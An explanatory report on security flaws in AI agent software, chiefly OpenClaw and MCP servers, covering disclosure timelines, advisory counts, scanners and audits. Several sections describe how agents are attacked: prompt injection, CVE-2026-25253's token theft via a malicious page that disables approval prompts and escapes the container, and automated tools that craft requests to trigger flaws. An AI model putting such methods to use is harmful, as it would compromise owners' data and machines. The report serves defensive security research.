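# How fast security flaws in AI agent software are found, and whether defenders find them before attackers

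## Agent software and the life of a security flaw

A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software turns some of that text into actions through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, files or messaging accounts. It often acts on a computer that holds its owner's passwords, mail and documents, so a security flaw in the software can give a stranger access to all of them. Researchers have reported hundreds of these flaws since 2025. Attackers look for them too, so an owner's safety depends on how quickly each side works.

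OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a good example of how agent software is designed. Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, and it became Moltbot and then OpenClaw in January 2026. It runs on the owner's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) maps its components and sorts the 470 advisories that researchers filed against it in under eleven weeks.

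### One request, from message to machine

Suppose the owner sends the assistant a Telegram message asking it to rename a folder of invoices. A channel adapter, the component that handles Telegram, receives the message, checks the sender against a list of permitted accounts and passes the message to the gateway. Other components connect to the gateway, which authenticates each connection and routes each request.

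The agent runtime then assembles the model's input from the new message, the earlier conversation, some standing instruction files and the instructions of any installed skills (packages that add an ability to the agent). The runtime sends this text to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the owner's own hardware. The model returns text, which can include a tool call (a structured request such as "list the files in this folder").

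The runtime handles simple calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. A call that needs a command on the owner's machine goes back through the gateway to a privileged process on that machine. That process checks the command against a list of allowed commands, checks whether the owner has approved it, and runs it. Depending on the configuration, the command runs either inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, or directly on the machine with full access to files and programs. The output returns to the model, which may call another tool or write its reply.

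Several of these steps cross a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. Some failures at these boundaries are specific to language models. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker puts instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. Many other failures are familiar from web security, such as a server accepting a connection without checking where it came from.

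Other agent software is exposed to attackers in different ways. Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and workflows with little code. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, note that its design favours running it as a service open to the internet, so attackers can often reach it directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data through programs called servers. Connecting an agent to a stranger's MCP server creates a new trust boundary. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a failure at this boundary in OpenCode, a coding agent. A malicious server could run code on a developer's Windows machine when the developer started to sign in.

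### Six dates

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a defect that lets someone do what the software's security rules should prevent. An exploit is a working method or piece of code that makes use of a flaw. Six events matter in a flaw's life:

- A programmer introduces it.
- A defender finds it, a defender being anyone who will report it to the maintainer.
- An attacker finds it.
- Someone publishes it.
- The maintainer releases a fix.
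- An owner installs the fix, on a different date for every machine.

The flaw's introduction comes first, and users can install a fix only once it exists. Otherwise, the events can happen in nearly any order, and some may never happen.

A flaw is usually made public in an advisory, a notice, mostly from the maintainer, that describes the flaw and its fix. Many flaws also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a published entry must contain the identifier, a prose description and at least one public reference. It doesn't have to include the date the flaw was discovered.

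A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a flaw with evidence of real attacks. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list if the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code against a system without the owner's permission, and owners have a clear remedy. An attack on a honeypot, which is a decoy system set up to record attacks, counts as evidence. Scanning for vulnerable machines doesn't count, nor does a proof of concept, which is an exploit a researcher writes to demonstrate a flaw. The company VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Under its *Coverage Criteria*, a public report of exploitation is enough, even if no fix exists. A zero-day is a flaw that someone attacks before its maintainer has published a fix.

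Outsiders can observe some of these dates much better than others. The release of a fix and the publication of a CVE have public timestamps. For open-source software, the version history usually shows when a programmer wrote the faulty code. Outsiders learn when a defender found a flaw only if the defender discloses the date. They can track the installation of fixes only on machines that respond to scans over the internet.

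An attacker's discovery leaves no public trace. The attacker can read the source code, test an exploit on a private copy and wait. Nobody else can notice until there is an attack, and then only if a victim or a honeypot records it and someone recognises the record as an attack. The date of the first observed attack is therefore only the latest possible date of the attacker's discovery, which may have happened months earlier.

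The same problem affects time to exploit, the interval from a flaw's publication to the first observed attack (negative if the attack came first). False alarms aside, the measured interval is always at least as long as the real one. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23% of the 495 flaws newly listed as exploited had evidence of attack on or before the day their CVE was published. For the other 77%, the figures do not show whether exploitation began before or after publication. A first observed attack three weeks after publication could come from someone who learned of the flaw from the advisory, or from someone who had used it undetected since the previous year.

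### CVE-2026-25253

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in OpenClaw that let a malicious web page take over an agent running on the visitor's computer. The flaw was in the Control UI, the web page an owner uses to manage the gateway. According to the maintainer's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), this page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address, and sent it the stored token, which gives its holder the owner's access. A link that named an attacker's server as the gateway therefore sent the token to the attacker.

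Most people run OpenClaw so that it accepts connections only from its own machine, which makes a stolen token of little direct use to an attacker. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a report from one of the two companies that found the flaw, explains how an attacker gets past this restriction. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from interacting freely with another site. That rule does not cover WebSockets, the kind of connection OpenClaw's gateway uses, so a WebSocket server has to check which site a request came from. The gateway did not check, so the attacker's page could connect to the agent from inside the victim's browser and present the token.

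The token carried administrator rights, which let the attacker turn off the prompts that ask the owner to approve dangerous commands, move commands out of the container and then run anything. Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher who assembled the attack, told The Hacker News (2026) that the prompts and the container are meant to contain a misbehaving model, and that users might wrongly expect them to protect against this attack. The model plays no part in depthfirst's version of the attack. The fix addresses the first step by requiring the owner to confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects to it.

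The other finder was Ethiack, a security company that pointed its automated AI tester, Hackian, at a running copy of OpenClaw. According to Branquinho's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (2026), Hackian started at 13:21 UTC on 26 January 2026 and had a confirmed flaw at 15:05. Ethiack reported it to the maintainers that evening and submitted a fix the next day at their request. The fix entered the project's main source code late on 28 January. depthfirst's own AI system found the flaw by tracing how data moved through the source code. The company does not say when, but it mentions that someone else had reported the same bug. Snyk's commercial database of flaws credits Levin and André Baptista of Ethiack in its entry *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026).

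Two companies using different methods found the same serious flaw in a program less than three months old, one of them in under two hours. An attacker with a similar tool could also have found it, before or after 26 January, and the public record would not show it.

The OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-25253 was public by 1 February 2026 at the latest. That is the date of the official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), of the US government's copy, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), and of depthfirst's report. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) therefore gives too late a date when it places the first public disclosure on 3 February, in SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant*. Ethiack's post is dated 29 January, a day before the maintainer released the repaired version, 2026.1.29, but Ethiack has since edited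 the post, so how much it revealed on the first day is uncertain. The repair itself was in public source code from 28 January, and a careful reader could have worked back from it to the flaw. The choice among these dates changes any time to exploit by up to six days. VulnCheck counts from the CVE entry, which gives 1 February.

| Event | Date for CVE-2026-25253 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Unknown | GitHub lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected and gives no date |
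| Found by a defender | 26 January 2026 | Branquinho; depthfirst's date is unknown |
| Found by an attacker | Unknown | None |
| Fixed | 28 January in source code, 30 January in a release | Branquinho; The Hacker News |
| Published | 1 February | MITRE |
| Fix installed | Different for each machine | No complete record |

On 3 February, CISA noted in the CVE entry that a proof of concept for the flaw existed, but recorded no attacks. A day later, the University of Toronto wrote that there was no confirmed widespread exploitation. On 19 February, Cheek (2026) reported for the security company Flare, in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, that criminals were using this flaw among other methods. However, the report describes no incident in which someone used it. The report also attaches the CVE number to a campaign that did not need a flaw of this kind, because it relied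 on fake add-ons whose instructions told users to download malware.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a third-party tracker, shows the flaw on VulnCheck's KEV list from the same day, 19 February. Since VulnCheck accepts any public report, the listing may rest on Cheek's article alone. VulnCheck's half-year report names OpenClaw among the AI products that attackers exploited, and also among products where attackers used a flaw found with AI. The second description would fit this flaw, but the report doesn't identify the flaw.

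The evidence on whether attackers used CVE-2026-25253 is therefore weak either way. The attack begins when a person opens a web page, so a honeypot that only waits for incoming connections would miss it. An attack on a private laptop would show up, if at all, as a changed setting or an odd command in a log that few owners read.

### What it takes for defenders to succeed

A machine escapes a flaw if its owner installs the fix before an attacker uses the flaw against it. Let $D$ be the date a defender finds the flaw, $r$ the time until the maintainer releases a fix, and $u$ the further time until this particular owner installs it. Let $A$ be the date an attacker learns of the flaw and $e$ the time the attacker then needs to prepare an exploit and reach this machine. The owner is safe when

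$$D + r + u < A + e.$$

Defenders find a flaw first when $D < A$, but their lead of $A - D$ does not protect an owner whose $r + u$ is longer than that lead plus $e$. Because $u$ and $e$ differ from one machine to the next, the same flaw can seriously harm some owners and leave others unharmed, so the result for a flaw as a whole is the share of machines protected.

Publication also limits $A$. An attacker who hasn't found the flaw independently can read about it in the advisory, so $A$ is no later than the publication date for any attacker who follows advisories. Owners learn from the same advisory that they need to update.

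For CVE-2026-25253, $r$ was only about four days. The release came two days before the CVE entry and depthfirst's step-by-step account, so owners who updated in those two days had the fix before anyone could learn of the flaw from either. Scans suggest that many did not update promptly. Securonix, a security company, relayed a count of 40,214 OpenClaw instances exposed to the internet, with 63% of observed deployments vulnerable. These scans miss agents that accept connections only from their own machine, which this attack could also reach. If an attacker had found the flaw before Ethiack did, even owners who updated within an hour of the release on 30 January would have been open to attack until then.

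## How flaws are found and how fast they are reported

OpenClaw's maintainers have published hundreds of advisories since CVE-2026-25253, which became public in the first days of the series. The total depends partly on how unsafe the program is, but also on how hard people are looking for flaws and what the maintainers agree to call a flaw.

### The OpenClaw series

Suwansathit and colleagues divide their 470 advisories into three waves. A month later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fetched the list again for *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* from GitHub, which hosts OpenClaw's code, and got 602. The 132 additional advisories cover a fourth period.

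| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 46 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 30 | 4.4 |

The daily rate nearly tripled in the second half of February and then fell back to about where it began. These averages hide some variation. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that the project's security page listed 255 advisories on 10 March. The first two waves add up to 223, so the maintainers published about three a day in early March and about six a day from 10 March until 15 April. Their schedule may explain part of this, because an advisory is dated the day they publish it, which can be weeks after the flaw was reported.

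One number in Suwansathit and colleagues' paper does not fit the others. A table compares the full set of advisories with a February snapshot of 190, which is 33 fewer than the first two waves contain. The snapshot may have been taken a few days before the end of the month, since at 12.5 advisories a day the total would have passed 190 around 26 February. But the table also labels the snapshot as the initial coordinated audit, which is how the text describes the first wave of 73.

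"Coordinated" may be the wrong word for either. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort reports the security company AISLE's count of who received credit for the first 73 advisories. AISLE had 15 credits, the next finder had nine, and 31 went to people outside the top six. That looks more like many people searching the same program separately.

The most recent count, in *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), is 629 advisories on 23 September. It comes from GitHub's central database and includes only advisories that GitHub had reviewed, which recently took about 20 days on average. The project's own list may be longer, so the difference between 629 and 602 does not reliably show how many advisories were published after 15 May. Still, at 4.4 a day the project's list would have grown to nearly 1,200 by 23 September, and GitHub would have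 had to leave almost half of it unreviewed. Publication more likely slowed sharply over the summer.

### Reports that the maintainers rejected

OpenClaw's published list of flaws leaves out most of the reports people send in. Steinberger writes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The remaining 28 were presumably still waiting for a decision.

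The maintainers closed as invalid 95 of the 109 reports that GitHub listed as critical (87%), compared with 54% of the other 1,200. Some reporters complained that the agent runs commands, which its owner installed it to do. Others pointed out that someone who already has the owner's token can do harm with it.

The maintainers themselves judge what counts as "invalid", based on what they think the software should prevent. OpenClaw's security policy assumes one trusted person per agent. If colleagues share an agent, each of them can use all of its tools. The maintainers consider this intended behavior, but an office that shares an agent might well consider it a flaw.

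Steinberger similarly disputes *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers switched off the guardrails and gave the agents broad shell access, so their results don't describe the default setup. Rejected reports stay private on GitHub, so outsiders can't check how many of the 746 they would have accepted.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) provides one outside check, on a different set of reports. The researchers collected 358 entries labelled as security-related from OpenClaw's public issue tracker, read them, and kept 180 as concrete security reports. People with no stake in the project therefore rejected about half of the entries, which makes the maintainers' 57% easier to believe.

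### Why the count can change when the software does not

OpenClaw's fame attracts people who look for flaws in it. Fort reports that the project had 200,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) in mid-February, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) puts the number at about 388,000 by 26 August. A program with identical code but only fifty users would contain the same flaws and might have no advisories.

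People who look for flaws also want credit. An advisory usually names the person who reported the flaw, and Steinberger describes every CVE against OpenClaw as a career trophy. Security companies have the same motive. Fort's post ranks the finders of the first 73 advisories, with AISLE at the top. A flaw can be real and still have been found because the program is well known.

The number of flaws counted also depends on the catalogue used. A maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory alone, but only an authorised organisation can assign a CVE. According to Gooding, OpenClaw had published more than 200 advisories within about three weeks, and 170 of them had no CVE. VulnCheck offered to look into assigning the missing CVEs. One OpenClaw maintainer replied that GitHub advisories were fine at this stage, and MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, objected to a bulk request.

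Anyone who counted CVEs that month would have seen only a minority of the flaws. Many companies would have missed the rest too, because most of their scanning and patching tools look for CVEs. If someone assigns the missing identifiers later, the CVE count will jump even though no one has found new flaws. GitHub's database had a similar jump in 2022, which Segal and colleagues trace to the company's import of years of older records.

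Language models have made reports much easier to write. A person can ask a model to review a program and submit the answer within minutes, whether or not it is right, so valid and invalid reports can both increase. The increase is not limited to OpenClaw. Segal and colleagues found 10,492 reviewed advisories across all projects in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years. That is about four times the earlier rate, and OpenClaw accounts for only 6% of the total. AI-assisted searching seems the most likely cause of such broad growth, although Segal and colleagues do not test this.

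One mistake can also produce many advisories. OpenClaw decides whether a command is on the allowed list by examining its text. Suwansathit and colleagues describe several unrelated ways to disguise a command to get past this check, and researchers reported them separately. The project also has fifteen adapters for chat services, each with its own code for checking senders, so programmers can repeat the same error in several of them. A maintainer who rewrote the check in one place might have published only one advisory.

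OpenClaw's code kept changing during these months. GitHub lists more than 80,000 commits (saved changes to the code) between November 2025 and late August 2026, or roughly 300 a day. Some of those changes removed flaws and others must have added them, so the advisories come from a set of flaws that programmers were adding to while researchers were finding them.

### Manual audits and bounties

In a manual audit, reviewers read the design and the code, work out what each part is supposed to prevent, and look for ways around it. People are good at noticing that a check is missing, which is hard to write an automatic rule for. But audits are slow and cover only what the reviewers have time for. They also describe the code as it stood that month, so at 300 commits a day they go out of date quickly.

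A careful audit can also miss many flaws. The security company Trail of Bits quotes a maintainer of an open-source project that had been audited the year before and had since received a stream of AI-written reports. In a new search using an OpenAI model, Trail of Bits found nine more vulnerabilities in four days.

A bounty programme pays outsiders only for the valid flaws they report, which lets a project have many more people looking for flaws than it could hire. But a bad report takes almost no effort to send, and the maintainers still have to read it. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool built into a vast number of other programs, closed their bounty programme in January 2026. Steinberger writes that they were overwhelmed by reports that sounded technical but contained nothing exploitable. Language models had made such reports easier to write, and people could still hope to earn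 a reward by sending them.

### Code scanners

A code scanner compares source code with a library of patterns for known mistakes, without running the program. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, to see how many of OpenClaw's known flaws they would have caught. Their collection, OpenClawBench, contains the 446 advisories for which they could recover faulty code that the scanners could read. They wrote new rules aimed at agent software, using only the 229 advisories from before April, and tested everything once on the 217 that came later.

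| Scanner | Caught with standard rules | Caught with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

With standard rules, the two scanners together caught 68 of the 217 flaws, less than a third. Even that overstates their performance, because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the maintainers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the warning was about something else. The standard rules mostly cover mistakes found in ordinary web applications, and they have no patterns for the places where an agent loads a skill or passes a tool call to the machine. Semgrep's standard rules caught none of the 15 flaws in which a shortcut file leads the program outside the folder it should stay in, while the new rules caught 13.

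The new rules raise many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues ran them on OpenClaw's full source code as it stood in June, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. The team examined 25 from each, and only three in each sample showed the mistake that the rule describes. At that rate, someone has to read about eight warnings to find one worth pursuing, and an attacker may still be unable to exploit that one. A maintainer who already receives a dozen reports a day is unlikely to want the extra work.

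Some flaws have no pattern for a scanner to match. If a list of forbidden commands lacks one dangerous entry, the code looks the same as code with a complete list, so a scanner would need information about which commands belong on the list. Even with the new rules, neither scanner caught more than half of the 16 flaws of this type. OpenClawBench also contains only flaws that somebody had already found, so it cannot measure how the scanners would do on flaws that everyone has missed.

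### Confirming flaws in MCP servers

The false alarms come from checking only the source code. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the source code of MCP servers, then tests each suspected flaw by attacking a running copy of the server.

The system first traces data through the server's source code, from each tool's inputs to operations that could do harm, such as running a shell command. When it finds a route with no adequate check, it identifies the tool the route belongs to. A language model then writes a request that should lead an agent to use that tool, and the system gives the request to an agent connected to the server. If the attack fails, the system revises the request using a record of what happened and tries again. It counts a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the hostile input reached the dangerous operation, and the attack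 had a visible effect.

Sun and colleagues ran this system on 39,884 public repositories and confirmed 106 previously unreported flaws, 67 of which had CVEs by the time of the paper. That is about one flaw per 376 repositories, but the system covers only three types: injected commands, access to files outside the permitted folder, and tricking the server into sending requests to addresses it should not contact. It does not check for faulty authentication or bad configuration. It also skips tools whose stated purpose is to run any command they receive, because running commands is not a flaw in such a tool, even if connecting it to an agent is unwise.

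The team tested VIPER-MCP and two existing scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two experts had found no flaws of the relevant kind. VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. One existing scanner missed 64% of the vulnerable servers and raised false alarms on 43% of the clean ones. The second missed 73% and raised false alarms on 25%.

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Its ten misses involved types of flaw it does not look for, so they must all be among the other 63. It therefore missed about one in six of the flaws that other people found, which is still far better than its rivals' overall results.

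The number of flaws the tool finds depends heavily on the language model it uses. When Sun and colleagues tried combinations of five smaller models on 130 vulnerable servers, the best combination triggered a flaw on 88 of them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the requests for the same servers, the number was close to zero because that model refused to help with an attack.

A full run took about 15 minutes per server in a sample of 500. At that speed, one machine would need about 430 days to cover all 39,884 repositories, and 430 machines would need about a day. Sun and colleagues have released the system, so an attacker can run it too.

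### AI-assisted search and the OpenClaw audit

Other researchers let a model direct more of the work. AISLE's 15 OpenClaw advisories came from an AI system that the company had used on the project for about two weeks. Fort describes the most serious flaw, which was in an extension that lets people phone the agent. The extension was meant to accept only callers on a permitted list, but it also accepted calls with no caller ID, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings were also failures to check who was making a request.

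Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a larger effort that the company runs with OpenAI. Its engineers search open-source projects with OpenAI's models, check the results, and write fixes with the maintainers. In the first week, they worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of bugs, submitted 64 sets of code changes, and filed 51 public issues. They reported more issues privately. Many of the changes were tests or ordinary improvements, so none of these figures is a count of security flaws.

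Much of the gain came from speed. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Setting it up for a large codebase takes skill, but in one project a model did it in under a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its own specialists would have needed two to three weeks. The engineers also had models look for mistakes similar to old CVEs elsewhere in the code, and compare programs that implement the same standard to see where they behave differently.

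OpenClaw went through the same programme. Its blog describes the work as a broad security audit by Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's September 2026 post, reports that the auditors confirmed 24 flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. These took up 27 private advisories, so even here the two counts differ. According to the summary, the maintainers have fixed everything that needed action.

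Several of the flaws involved an agent losing track of permissions partway through a long task. For example, an agent might pass a job to the next step without the limits that applied to it, or continue a job after the owner had withdrawn access. In other cases the program checked one thing and then acted on another. A scanner would have trouble finding these flaws, since each piece of code can look correct by itself.

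The absence of critical flaws among the audit's 24 is only weak evidence that they were less severe than the flaws in OpenClawBench. Only 12 of the 446 OpenClawBench advisories are critical, so 24 flaws from the same mix would include no critical ones about half the time. The small number of high-severity flaws is stronger evidence. About a third of the OpenClawBench advisories are high or critical, so the same mix would have given the auditors about eight, but they found two. Earlier searchers may have already removed most of the serious flaws that these methods can find. The auditors may also have been stricter about rating flaws as severe, or concentrated on parts of the program where less was at stake.

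Searches like these are becoming routine. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to search 25 open-source projects and flagged 493 issues, about 20 per project. The article calls them "issues" in its headline but "flaws" in its page title. The difference affects the count because removing an unneeded feature reduces the attack surface (the points at which an outsider can reach the system) even if that feature contained no flaw. Paganini (2026), in *Claude Helps Secure Open Source as Anthropic Offers Free Vulnerability Scanning*, reports that Anthropic now offers open-source maintainers a free AI scanner, which lets them search their own code before outsiders do.

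### The work that follows a report

Trail of Bits writes that finding bugs is now the easy part. Someone still has to confirm each finding, decide how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and arrange publication. On a volunteer project, the same few people do all of this. Steinberger says most of OpenClaw's maintainers have day jobs. He used to stop everything else when a security report arrived, which became impossible when reports went from five a year to fifteen a day.

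Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports, especially if they compare the lines of code that each report concerns. False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder for them to spot. Without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical, which may help explain why OpenClaw's maintainers rejected so many reports with that rating. The best remedy was a document from the project explaining what the software is meant to protect and what counts as serious. OpenClaw now has one, along with an automated tool that sorts incoming issues.

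OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* presents the programme partly as a way to reduce maintainers' workload, since security engineers review each finding before passing it on. Good reports seem to get fast responses. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

The burden matters to owners because real flaws may wait behind false reports, which would lengthen $r$, the time between a defender's discovery and the release of a fix. Evidence from larger organisations suggests that this has not happened so far. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, includes a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time to a fix was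 between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

Google's Chrome developers became somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders over the same period. The median time to a fix was 50 days in 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. But Google can pay people to read reports, and vendors who work towards a 120-day deadline may absorb extra work without missing it, so neither result is strong evidence about projects run by volunteers.

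Maintainers have also begun to use AI to fix flaws. Segal and colleagues searched the fixes behind GitHub's reviewed advisories for signs of coding agents, such as a credit line in the commit. They found 469 advisories with such signs, 249 of them rated high or critical in severity. The real number is probably higher, because many agents leave no credit line. GitHub took about as long to review these 469 advisories as it did to review others from the same months.

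### Why a discovery rate is hard to measure

Measuring how fast flaws are reported requires a set of flaws and a date for each one, and for agent software both are uncertain. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) tried to assemble every CVE about the Model Context Protocol up to February 2026. They searched the catalogue for "MCP" or the full name and found 119 records, or 108 after removing duplicates and empty entries. Of these, 72 were unrelated to the protocol, because "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging, industrial control systems and healthcare. Excluding another eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed left 24 CVEs.

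Plotting the raw search results would have overstated the number of flaws by a factor of five. The number also depends on which flaws are included. Sun and colleagues ran a similar search to build their test set, found 146 candidates and kept 63. They excluded flaws in client programs and development kits, which make up 13 of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' count. They also searched GitHub's advisories as well as the US government's copy of the CVE catalogue.

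The dates are even less reliable. Fourteen of the 24 records are dated January 2025, because many of the source records gave only a year and the team's software converted a bare year to 1 January. A chart of these data therefore shows a large burst of discoveries soon after the protocol's release, then very few until the following winter. The team points out the problem and advises caution about monthly trends. A researcher could correct most of the chart using the timestamps of the CVE entries, but it would then show when the flaws were published rather than when they were found.

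There is also no record of how many people examined OpenClaw in the second half of February, how many hours they spent, or how many found nothing. Without that, 12.5 advisories a day could mean that flaws were easy to find or that many people were looking. Sun and colleagues do better by stating how many repositories they searched and how long each one took.

### What a rising or falling count can show

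The number of advisories a project publishes in a month, $C$, can be written as

$$C = F \times s \times k,$$

where $F$ is the number of flaws in the software, $s$ is the share of them that searchers find and maintainers publish that month, and $k$ is the average number of advisories per flaw. Outsiders see only $C$.

OpenClaw's rate tripled in February, but $F$ can hardly have tripled within two weeks. More likely, $s$ rose as the program became famous and more people ran their tools on it. The later fall is harder to explain. Steinberger wrote in the spring that fewer reports were arriving because the software had been hardened, which would mean a smaller $F$. But $s$ would also fall if researchers had found the easy flaws and moved on to a newer program, or if the maintainers had become stricter about what they accept. The severity of the audit's findings partly supports Steinberger's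 explanation, though one audit can't settle the question.

To separate these explanations, someone could hold $s$ as steady as possible by running the same search, with the same model and budget, on the January version of OpenClaw and on the current one. A large drop in confirmed flaws would then be good evidence that the software had improved, at least against that kind of search.

A high count, after duplicates and invalid reports are removed, means that the software contained many flaws and gives owners a practical reason to install updates often. A low count can result from careful programming or from few people looking for flaws. Nobody had previously reported any of the 106 flaws that Sun and colleagues confirmed in servers. Neither a high count nor a low one includes flaws that only attackers know about.

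## Mapping where an agent can be attacked

Published advisories show where people have found flaws, but they reveal little about the parts of a program nobody has examined. Security engineers try to identify those parts by mapping the attack surface. They list the inputs, mark the trust boundaries each input crosses, trace what the input can reach, and ask what an attacker would gain by reaching it.

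An engineer can do most of this mapping for an online shop by reading the code. The search box accepts text, the server checks it, and a fixed sequence of functions passes it to the database. Every step of the mapping is harder for an agent, because a model decides at run time what happens next.

### Following an input through an agent

An agent that browses the web and reads mail takes input from anyone who can publish a page or send it a message. It can also take input from files it wrote earlier. OpenClaw adds several files of instructions and memories to the model's input on every turn, and Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that the agent can edit these files itself. If the agent saves a sentence from a web page in one of these files, that sentence may still be among its instructions a week later.

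Trust boundaries are hard to draw because the owner's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text. OpenClaw used to store a message from one agent to another under the same label as a message from the owner. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the fix, which records where each message came from and adds a short note for the model to read. The note helps, but it is also text, and the model may not give it the right weight.

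Tracing an input is the step that changes most with agents. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ordinary applications, whose programmers fix in advance which function can call which, with agents that chain tool calls and make up the arguments as they go. An agent with 20 tools has 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, before counting the arguments. Nobody can test them all, so a cautious engineer assumes that any text reaching the model can reach any tool. That assumption is safe, but it makes nearly every input look dangerous, so it gives little help in deciding where to start.

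The result of a trace also depends on which model is making the choices. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test attacks on OpenClaw and five related products. In OpenClaw, attempts to steal data succeeded 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4-Mini. The software mattered too. With Kimi K2.5 in both, attacks that tried to spread to other machines succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, a cloud service built on it. These percentages are rough because each type of attack had only about 16 tests. Still, a map made for one combination of model and software may be wrong for another.

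What an attacker gains often depends on a combination of ordinary features, so an engineer who examines each feature separately may find nothing to fix. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb: an agent is in serious danger if it can see private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. A useful personal assistant does all three.

A finished map usually ties each threat to a place in the code. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* describes an attacker who gradually shifts the premises of a conversation over many messages. It rates the threat as high and assigns it to the folder that handles stored sessions. A programmer can change the code there to limit how much old conversation the model sees, but can't remove the model's susceptibility to manipulation by correcting a line of code.

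### Ten surfaces in OpenClaw

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into ten surfaces and assign each of the 470 advisories to one. The last column below, calculated from their counts, covers only the 280 advisories added after their February snapshot.

| Surface | What it covers | February | April | Share of the 280 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections to the program that routes requests | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) | 28.9% |
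| Message channels | Adapters for Telegram, Slack and other services | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) | 30.0% |
| Command filter | The check on which commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) | 11.1% |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's request to a running tool | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) | 10.4% |
| Container | The isolation around the agent's commands | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) | 7.9% |
| Plugins and skills | Add-ons and how owners get them | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) | 7.5% |
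| Context window | Everything the model reads during a session | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) | 2.1% |
| Host operating system | The owner's files, shell and network | 0 | 3 (0.6%) | 1.1% |
| Model provider | The connection to the language model | 0 | 2 (0.4%) | 0.7% |
| Messages between agents | Requests that one agent sends another | 0 | 1 (0.2%) | 0.4% |

The command filter's count rose by 31, but its share fell because researchers were finding even more flaws elsewhere. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the filter had become safe. The gateway and the message channels account for 59% of the added advisories, compared with 39% of the February ones.

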